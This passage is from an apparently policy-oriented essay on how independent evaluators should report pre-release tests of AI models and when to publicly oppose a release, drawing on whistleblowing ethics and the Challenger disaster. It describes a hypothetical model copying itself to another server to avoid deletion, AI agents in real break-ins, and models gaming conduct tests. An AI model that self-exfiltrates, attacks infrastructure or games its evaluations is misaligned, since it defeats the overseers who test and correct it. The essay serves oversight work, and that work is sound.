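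The letter would not have prevented the redactions in November, since Anthropic could have defended most of them as protecting intellectual property. The nonprofit should also ask for the right to say when the developer has removed something and whether the nonprofit's conclusions depend on the removed material. METR secured both rights for its November reports, under an approach to transparency that it published on 14 October. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a METR proposal from the same month, describes how developers could work with METR to produce and share evidence on what their internal incidents show about their models' alignment, whether their AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable models.

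The contract for Heron should list the facts about access that the nonprofit can always publish: the dates, the checkpoint, the tools and whether the safeguards were on. It should give the developer two working days to request redactions, after which the nonprofit can publish. METR's verdict on Anthropic's models of 15 July came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. That delay was acceptable for a review of past risk, but a caveat about Heron has to appear before the release to influence it.

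The nonprofit should also settle how to report disagreements. If the developer can edit the nonprofit's text, the result may be a compromise that neither believes, so it is better for the developer to write a reply under its own name. If either side ends the test early, the other should be free to say so.

If the developer refuses all of this, the nonprofit could still accept the checkpoint, because it could at least warn the developer privately about anything it found. But it should then insist that the developer not mention the test in public. Otherwise the developer could advertise that outsiders had tested Heron while preventing them from telling anyone what they found.

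### Publishing evidence so that readers can judge

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but she wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report a probability and leave the decision to others, whereas Cotra wants readers to be able to work out the probability themselves. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had judged hard scientific questions correctly.

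Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' public claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks outside evaluators should spend less effort checking claims and more producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for creative ways to test them.

She expects three benefits from publishing the results. Companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. They now do this mainly through public documents, because sharing such details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about safety standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, since nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a lenient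 one if only the verdict is published.

Apollo Research prefers to organise its work around a developer's safety claims and to report publicly whether each one holds up. An evaluator that does this can state in its caveat exactly which claim it could not confirm. Whether this works depends on how precise the claims are. The nonprofit can test a claim by Heron's developer that the release version can't break into a water company, but if the developer claims only that Heron is "safe for wide use", the nonprofit will do better to follow Cotra's advice and publish its run counts, methods and the reasons for its own estimate.

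Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. For the report on the Hugging Face break-in, she and her colleagues published an appendix on their methods but not their code or the prompts they gave their AI analysts. She still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is about as good as her own. Readers of METR's November assessment cannot interpret it as well as METR can, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that shaped METR's view.

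### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Some evidence would help people cause harm if it were published. The Canadian institute, whose guide is part of the work of an international network of government AI institutes, wants evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default, with a few exceptions. They should withhold attack methods, as well as test questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks. They should also withhold part of any test set, because developers may train later models on whatever is public. For example, if the nonprofit published its whole simulation, Heron's successor might break into the network only because it had seen it during training.

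The institute recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. The public could learn how the nonprofit built and checked its simulation, see a harmless made-up sample, and read the results under headings like those in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. A government institute could also see the logs, and the developer would receive everything, including the weaknesses it needs to fix.

Evidence that could speed up AI development is harder to handle. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions in November made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The risk of speeding up other companies is a serious objection to publishing the details, since METR was investigating whether AI development is becoming dangerously fast. It also conflicts with the first benefit on Cotra's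 list, because a public report that lets companies learn a rival's safety practices can also reveal its training methods.

Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to redact the same details even if they were harmless, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was necessary for safety. A government body with no stake in the company could read the full version and publish its opinion on how much was necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but thinks the US Congress should demand the complete text.

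### When readers see approval or alarm

Even a precise caveat can mislead people who read only part of it. A company could quote only METR's agreement that the risk from the July models was low, and a critic could quote only its suspicion that they had crossed a warning threshold. The nonprofit can make selective quotation harder by putting the finding and its limits in the same sentence. It can also require the developer to reproduce its summary in full wherever the developer mentions the test. The summary should state plainly that the nonprofit has not judged whether Heron is safe to release.

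Readers can also take missing evidence as a sign of danger. Mowshowitz inferred from the redactions in the November assessment that METR had a stronger case for acceleration than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR had written that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other readers could have inferred instead that METR had little evidence for its conclusion.

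An evaluator can prevent much of this guesswork by stating how far, and in which direction, the withheld evidence changed its estimate. In the table's example, the nonprofit writes that its estimate would have been 1% rather than 2% without the information about Heron's training. Readers then know that the missing evidence made the nonprofit somewhat more worried, without learning how the developer trained the model. The developer might object that even this sentence makes Heron look worse. But if the contract allows redactions only on listed grounds, such as security and intellectual property, the developer can't have the sentence removed for that reason.

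## Openly opposing a release

As of early December 2026, no outside evaluator appears to have publicly opposed a named AI model before its release.

### The record so far

Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 comes closest to open opposition. But Apollo gave the advice privately, and the public learned of it only when Anthropic released a later version of the model (Wiggers, *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version*, 2025).

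METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports on named models, dating from March 2023 to September 2026. Fourteen came out on the day of the model's release or later. METR published the other, on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June 2026, as the limited release began and 13 days before the general launch, but made no recommendation in it.

In June 2026 the White House went further and barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the company said it would disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers, Day (2026) reports in *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) gives national security as the reason. Two weeks later the government cleared Mythos for some American companies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful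 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). But this was a state using its authority over models that already had customers, so it doesn't show what an evaluator can achieve by objecting in public.

Some of the developers' own staff are worried too, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources.

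No evaluator has dissented, perhaps because no model has been dangerous enough or because private warnings have dealt with the worst problems. Evaluators may also have lacked the freedom to object. GPT-5's testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything from the period before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, quotes METR's chief executive as saying that its early work was under a non-disclosure agreement, without formal authorisation to alert anyone. The essay also says that unnamed insiders expect to lose access to models if they publicly criticise AI companies. The claim about losing access is hearsay, but METR has admitted leaving out some unflattering claims for the sake of its relationships.

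All of these explanations fit the facts, so the lack of dissent doesn't prove that evaluators have been too timid. Without cases of open dissent, nobody has data on how often it works, so the 60% chance of success in the worked case is a guess.

### Warnings about the whole industry

Evaluators speak much more freely about AI companies in general. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified at a US Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Painter said policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually seen AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Liu reports that Painter described the Hugging Face break-in as an offshoot of a more ambitious goal the agents had pursued (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).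 Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots".

Hobbhahn (2026) argues in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to keep it to its intended aims. When researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Hobbhahn asked senators for better monitoring and for independent evaluations throughout development. According to Liu, neither witness asked a company to hold back a particular model.

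An evaluator can consistently sound the alarm about the industry and oppose none of its releases. If each of the next 20 models has a 2% chance of doing serious harm, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will do so is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

In the worked case, the one-in-three chance that at least one of the 20 models causes serious harm is a good reason to ask Congress for new rules. But each model's 2% chance is far too low to justify publicly opposing its release.

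### De George's conditions for going public

In *Business Ethics*, the philosopher Richard De George argues that it is permissible for an employee to go public about an employer's product if the product will do serious harm to the public, the employee has reported the concern to a superior, and the employee has then exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary. His examples included the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear collision.

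Going public becomes obligatory if two more things are true. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that doing so will bring about the necessary change. The chance of success must also be worth the personal risk.

An outside evaluator with a few weeks of access can easily report a concern, but the other conditions are harder to meet. It can't say that a model *will* do serious harm, only that there is some chance of it, so it has to consider both how large the harm would be and how likely it is. The nonprofit also can't exhaust every channel in six days, whereas an employee may have months to work up through a company. It would be reasonable to require only that the nonprofit try each channel that could still change the release.

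The nonprofit's logs could convince an impartial observer that Heron broke into the simulation, but not that releasing Heron would be dangerous. For some threats, no available evidence would convince such an observer of the danger. Cotra notes that when a model does well on tests of its conduct, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game them, so two impartial observers could disagree about what the same results show.

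An evaluator may also have convincing evidence that it can't show anyone. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo, in its pilot at OpenAI, can't publish what employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo has a useful right to say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't have the evidence.

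The chance of success is the hardest condition to judge, because no evaluator has openly opposed a release. By De George's standard, then, an evaluator might often be allowed to dissent but could rarely be sure it had a duty to.

### Davis's objections

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis (1996) thinks this account misdescribes most whistleblowers. It treats going public as a way to prevent harm without too great a sacrifice, but whistleblowers often lose their jobs and careers. Many reveal something other than physical harm, such as fraud, and they seldom prevent the harm they reveal. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His testimony came too late to save the crew, yet few people would say he should have kept quiet.

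Davis argues that whistleblowers have a duty to speak because silence would make them complicit. This duty applies when they believe, correctly and with justification, that unless they reveal what they know, their own work will contribute to serious wrongdoing by an organisation they belong to.

An outside evaluator's work can contribute to a model's release. If Heron's developer advertises that outsiders tested the model, the nonprofit's name will reassure customers. The nonprofit then has a duty to correct any false impression, even if Heron is harmless and nobody changes their plans as a result. It can do that by publishing a caveat or asking the developer to stop using its name, so complicity alone doesn't require it to oppose the release.

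Davis is right that evaluators shouldn't need a chance of success to correct the record. They should still need one to ask a developer to stop, because a demand that has no effect can still damage the evaluator's credibility and access. Davis also requires that the belief be true, but this is of little use before a release, when the evaluator can know only whether its belief is justified.

Outside evaluators face different personal risks from a developer's employees because the developer can't fire them. But the ControlAI adviser notes that staff move between evaluators and AI companies and belong to the same social circles, so a researcher who signs a public objection may be criticising friends and a future employer.

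### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between sections of each booster. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap, and hot gas escaping through a joint could destroy the shuttle.

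The engineers expected the seals to be at about 29°F (−2°C). On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, hot gas had got past the first of the two seals in a joint. In the company's bench tests, a seal at 75°F regained contact with the metal after 2.4 seconds, while one at 50°F had not done so after ten minutes. Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure could kill the crew.

The evidence also had gaps. Gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold wasn't the only cause, and nobody had test data for a launch at 29°F. The engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F. NASA's managers challenged this, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and a senior executive told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers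 then decided to recommend the launch, over the objections of Boisjoly and a colleague. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, that Thiokol normally had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that night its engineers were trying to show that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

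But they had good evidence, as a comparison of all the flights shows. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA could examine, four had seals at 63°F or colder, and all four had damage in those joints. Only three of the 19 warmer flights did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because anyone choosing the 63°F cutoff has already seen the results. That night, the discussion concentrated on the flights with damage, which made the pattern much harder to see.

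The officials with the final say never heard about the dispute. An evaluator should therefore ask the developer to confirm that its warning has reached whoever will decide on the release.

### Who has to prove what

NASA had a rule that contractors must show they are ready, although its managers reversed it that night. Most AI releases have no equivalent rule. In the essay, the ControlAI adviser makes much the same complaint as Lund, arguing that evaluators let developers carry on until somebody proves that a particular model is dangerous, when developers ought to prove that their research won't kill everyone. One commenter replied that where no law covers a product, the public has to make the case for regulation. Drug companies had to prove that their medicines were safe and effective only after disasters and a public outcry.

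Neither side can prove its case. Thiokol couldn't prove that the booster would fail, and no developer can prove that a model will never do serious harm. Evaluators can't prove that a model is safe either. According to the essay, the UK AI Security Institute says it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe".

One workable arrangement is for the developer to give specific reasons why a release is safe, and for an evaluator who objects to show that one of the important reasons is wrong. If Heron's developer says the model's safeguards stop attacks on water companies, the nonprofit has to show only that they don't, without proving that some city will lose its water. The developer must then fix the safeguards or give another reason why the release is safe.

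If the developer gives no reasons, the nonprofit should say so in a published caveat. The lack of an explanation, like a failed measurement, is by itself poor grounds for publicly opposing the release.

People tell the Challenger story because the warning was right, which makes it a partly misleading case. Engineers first found damage to a booster seal after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Someone who had opposed every launch after that would have been wrong 22 times before being right. The swine flu warning of 1976 also came without proof, and it was wrong. A fair test of last-minute warnings would have to include those that were overruled without harm, which are rarely written about.

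### How sure an evaluator should be

Evaluators could borrow a fixed standard of proof from the courts. Most American civil cases use "more likely than not", meaning just over 50%. This suits disputes in which mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Courts require a higher standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for some decisions, such as ending a parent's rights to a child. Courts don't attach a number to this standard, but 75% is a reasonable reading.

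An evaluator could instead require less evidence as the possible harm rises, as the threshold formula does. The table compares the three approaches for open dissent, using the added cost (190 units) and added influence (20 percentage points) from the worked case.

| Standard | Probability of danger required | Harm for which the formula gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and convincing | About 75% | About 320 units |
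| More likely than not | Just over 50% | 950 units |
| A bar that falls as harm rises | 90% for 100 units, 49% for 1,000, 9% for 10,000 | Any |

Either fixed standard would be too strict for a catastrophe. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used data from earlier flights to estimate that a joint had at least a 13% chance of failing catastrophically at Challenger's launch temperature, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The researchers chose their model after the accident, which may have influenced the result. But if 13% is roughly right, a catastrophic failure was far less likely than not, and NASA should obviously still have waited for a warmer day.

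If the standard of evidence falls as the possible harm grows, an evaluator can justify any objection by imagining a large enough disaster. A fixed standard prevents this and gives the developer a clearer idea of what to expect. An evaluator can get most of the benefit of both by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence of what the model did and applying the falling standard only to what might happen as a result. The nonprofit should be at least 75% sure that Heron broke in before it says so in an objection, however bad the consequences might be. It can then oppose the release even if the probability of serious harm is much lower than 75%.

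The three invented findings below use the same costs and thresholds as the worked case unless they say otherwise.

### A rare behaviour under a contrived prompt

An evaluator tells a model called Plover to protect its goal at any cost and shows it a fake email saying that its developer will delete it. In 4 of 1,000 runs, Plover tries to copy itself to another server. The evaluator confirms from the transcripts that the attempts were real, and the true rate under this prompt is probably between 0.1% and 1%. Plover never tries this in 1,000 runs with ordinary prompts, and an older model that people have used for a year tries it in 3 of 1,000 runs with the contrived prompt.

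The nonprofit guesses there is a 50% chance that Plover will try this at least once in real use over a year, a 10% chance that an attempt would get past the developer's access controls, and a 10% chance that an escaped copy would do serious harm. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, which is just above the 0.3% threshold for a private warning and far below the 8% threshold for a published caveat.

The nonprofit should send a low-urgency private warning with the four transcripts. After the release, it can include the result in its full list of tests, along with the prompt and the older model's rate. A headline about an AI trying to escape would be accurate, but most readers would think the release had made the world more dangerous, and the comparison with the older model doesn't suggest that.

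If Plover also tried to copy itself under ordinary prompts, and got past realistic access controls nine times in ten, the estimate would rise to about 9%, which is enough to justify publishing a caveat. A higher rate under the contrived prompt alone would matter much less, because the main uncertainty is whether Plover would try this under other prompts and could succeed.

### A repeated result above the developer's own limit

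Suppose the nonprofit gets three weeks with the release version of Heron. The developer has promised to hold back any model that can break into critical infrastructure until its safeguards reliably prevent this. Heron gets into the simulated water company in 60 of 200 runs with the safeguards off and 24 of 200 with them on. A second team builds its own simulation, and Heron gets into that one in 9 of 50 runs with the safeguards on. An older model fails in all 200 of its runs.

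The true success rate on the first simulation with safeguards on is probably between 8% and 17%. At 12%, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The nonprofit can be nearly certain that the release would break the developer's promise.

It still needs to estimate the danger. It now puts the ability link at 0.95 and the safeguards link at 0.95. It raises the use link to 0.8, partly because of an attack that a security executive described at the Senate hearing. According to Liu, an AI system steered an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, so it shows that people will try this, but not that they will succeed. The executive added that many smaller American utilities can't monitor their networks properly.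 After talking to a water engineer, the nonprofit raises the harm link to 0.5. The total is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%

This is below the 49% threshold for open dissent, so the nonprofit starts with a private warning, takes it to the board and then publishes a caveat. The developer confirms the results but keeps its release date. The quieter objections now have about a 10% chance of working, which lowers the threshold for open dissent to about 28%.

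The nonprofit should now openly oppose the release. It should ask only for what it needs, which is that Heron be limited to vetted customers until an outside team has made 200 attempts with the safeguards on and failed every time. If a mistaken request for this limit would do half as much damage as a mistaken demand for a complete stop, the threshold falls to 16%. Even if dissent had only a 30% chance of success, the threshold for the narrower request would be 32%, and 36% would still exceed it.

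By De George's standard, the nonprofit may dissent and arguably has a duty to. It has tried every channel, and two teams' logs would convince most impartial observers that the safeguards don't work. The nonprofit can only guess whether it has a fair chance of success.

The answer depends most on the use and harm links. If those were 0.5 and 0.2, the total would be only 9%, and the nonprofit should then publish that the release breaks the developer's promise, without calling for anyone to stop it. It should also not oppose the release if a rival's model could already do the same thing just as easily, or if both simulations turned out to depend on the same unrealistic weakness. If the developer repaired the safeguards and the second team confirmed the repair, the nonprofit would no longer have a reason to oppose the release.

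### A grave risk that nobody could measure

The nonprofit fears that a model called Egret could help a small group make a virus that causes an epidemic. Egret answers all 40 of the nonprofit's written biology questions correctly, so the test can't measure the limit of its biology ability. Finding out whether it helps beginners in a laboratory would take three months, but Egret comes out in two weeks. The developer won't share its own results.

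The nonprofit puts the harm at 100,000 units, a hundred times the figure for Heron. It thinks the chance of serious harm could be anywhere from almost nothing to a few percent, with an average of 0.5%. That is far above the threshold for a private warning (0.003%). It is also above the threshold for a published caveat, which at this level of harm is

9 / (9 + 0.1 × 100,000) = 0.09%

The nonprofit's threshold for openly opposing the release is about 10%, after accounting for how much a false alarm would weaken its later warnings. It should therefore warn the developer at once, alert a government institute that could demand the missing results or test the model itself, and publish a statement that nobody outside the company has measured this risk. It can also privately ask the developer to limit the model's biology answers to vetted researchers until someone has done the laboratory trial.

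The nonprofit has reason to oppose Egret more mildly than Heron, even though the feared harm is an epidemic rather than an attack on a water company, because it has strong evidence about Heron and almost none about Egret in particular. Its argument against Egret would apply to every model that gets full marks on a written test, so it would do better to oppose the lack of a rule requiring developers to measure the risk. It can campaign for such a rule as openly as it likes.

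Direct evidence could change this. For example, if eight of ten beginners completed a difficult laboratory step with Egret's help and none of ten did without it, the nonprofit should redo its estimate and might well end up above 10%. A broken promise would also strengthen the nonprofit's case. If the developer's safety framework required a laboratory trial before release and the developer skipped it, the nonprofit could prove this and publicly ask the company to keep its word. The case for delay would be stronger still if the developer planned to publish the weights, since nobody could then undo the release.

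### When the evaluator's staff disagree

The nonprofit's staff may disagree about whether to dissent. They should each write down an estimate for every link before discussing it, so that the most senior person's view doesn't sway the others. Two people whose overall estimates are 5% and 50% may agree about everything except whether a water company could run its plant by hand. Asking an engineer would then be better than averaging their estimates.

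If they still disagree, the nonprofit needs a voting rule. Suppose each of five people has an 80% chance of recognising a real danger and a 20% chance of mistaking a safe model for a dangerous one.

| Rule for dissenting | Chance of objecting to a dangerous model | Chance of objecting to a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| At least three | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

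Requiring a majority is the best of the three rules for most purposes. Requiring unanimity would keep the nonprofit from publicly opposing the release in two out of three cases of real danger. The table makes all three rules look more reliable than they are, because colleagues who read the same logs tend to make the same mistakes.

The people who ran the tests should have a vote on whether to oppose the release. At Thiokol, the final poll before the Challenger launch included only managers. In its public statement, the evaluator should report the result of the vote and give the minority's main reason in a sentence or two. The developer will probably hear about the split anyway, and it would do more damage if it leaked.

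A staff member who thinks the nonprofit is wrong to keep quiet is in the position De George had in mind, that of an employee worried about an employer's decision. The nonprofit should give its staff a way to appeal to its board, and the board should reply before the release.

### Triggers written down before testing

People can agree more easily on what would justify an objection before anyone knows the results. Developers already do something similar with if-then commitments, which state that if a model reaches a certain ability, the company will add certain protections. Painter's *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* stresses that such policies are valuable as a road map for keeping safety in step with AI's progress, and that emergencies require clear guidelines. An evaluator could write a similar commitment about its own conduct. For Heron, it might look like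 this.

| Result | What the nonprofit will do |
|---|---|
| One confirmed break-in with the safeguards off | Warn the developer within a day |
| At least 10 break-ins in 200 runs of the release version with the safeguards on | Warn the board, and publish a caveat if there is no fix within three days |
| A second team also gets in with the safeguards on, and the developer keeps its release date | Vote on open dissent within a day |
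| The nonprofit can't finish the test | Publish that fact and the reason |

The limit of 10 in 200 is strict enough that a model with a low success rate would rarely reach it by chance. A model that gets in on 2% of attempts would reach the limit in less than 1% of tests, while one that gets in on 10% of attempts would reach it in more than 99% of tests.

Triggers set in advance make it harder for the nonprofit to back down, or to change the threshold after seeing a result it dislikes. They also let it show the developer that it would have treated any company the same way. The triggers should be based on test results and the developer's response rather than on a probability estimate, which staff can adjust without noticing.

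Open dissent should still require a vote. If the objection were automatic, the nonprofit couldn't take account of anything it hadn't foreseen, such as a rival releasing an equally capable model the day before. If a trigger is met and the staff vote against dissent, they should record why. They should also be free to dissent over a danger missing from the list, though they would have to explain why it couldn't wait. The developer can see the triggers in advance as long as the exact tasks stay secret, because it might otherwise train Heron to fail only those tasks.

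### Correcting a mistaken objection

An evaluator that objects to a release at a 36% chance of serious harm should expect no serious harm in nearly two out of three such cases. A year without an attack therefore wouldn't prove that the nonprofit had been wrong about Heron. An evaluator should state the probability in its objection so that people can later judge whether it was careless or cautious.

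It should still update its estimate. Suppose that half of the serious harm Heron might do in its first year would happen in the first six months. If nothing has happened by then, the chance that it would do serious harm in the remaining six months is

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64) = 22%

The nonprofit could publish this figure and reconsider whether it still wants the restriction.

A real error needs a faster response. If the nonprofit finds that an exposed password let Heron in, it should tell the developer immediately and publish a correction the same day, wherever it published the objection. It should explain what was wrong, because a faulty test undermines the finding and everything that followed from it, while a mistake about how water companies work changes only the risk judgement. It should leave the original statement online with a prominent note at the top, because deleting it would look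 like concealment and make it harder for others to learn from the mistake.

When the nonprofit withdraws an objection, it should say whether the objection was wrong or the developer fixed the problem. If the developer fixed it, the nonprofit should give the developer credit and say who tested the fix. If the objection names the condition for lifting it, such as 200 failed attempts by an outside team to reproduce the problem, nobody has to argue later about whether the developer has done enough.

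An evaluator can reasonably object on weaker evidence if mistakes are corrected quickly, because a false alarm does less damage when it lasts days instead of months.
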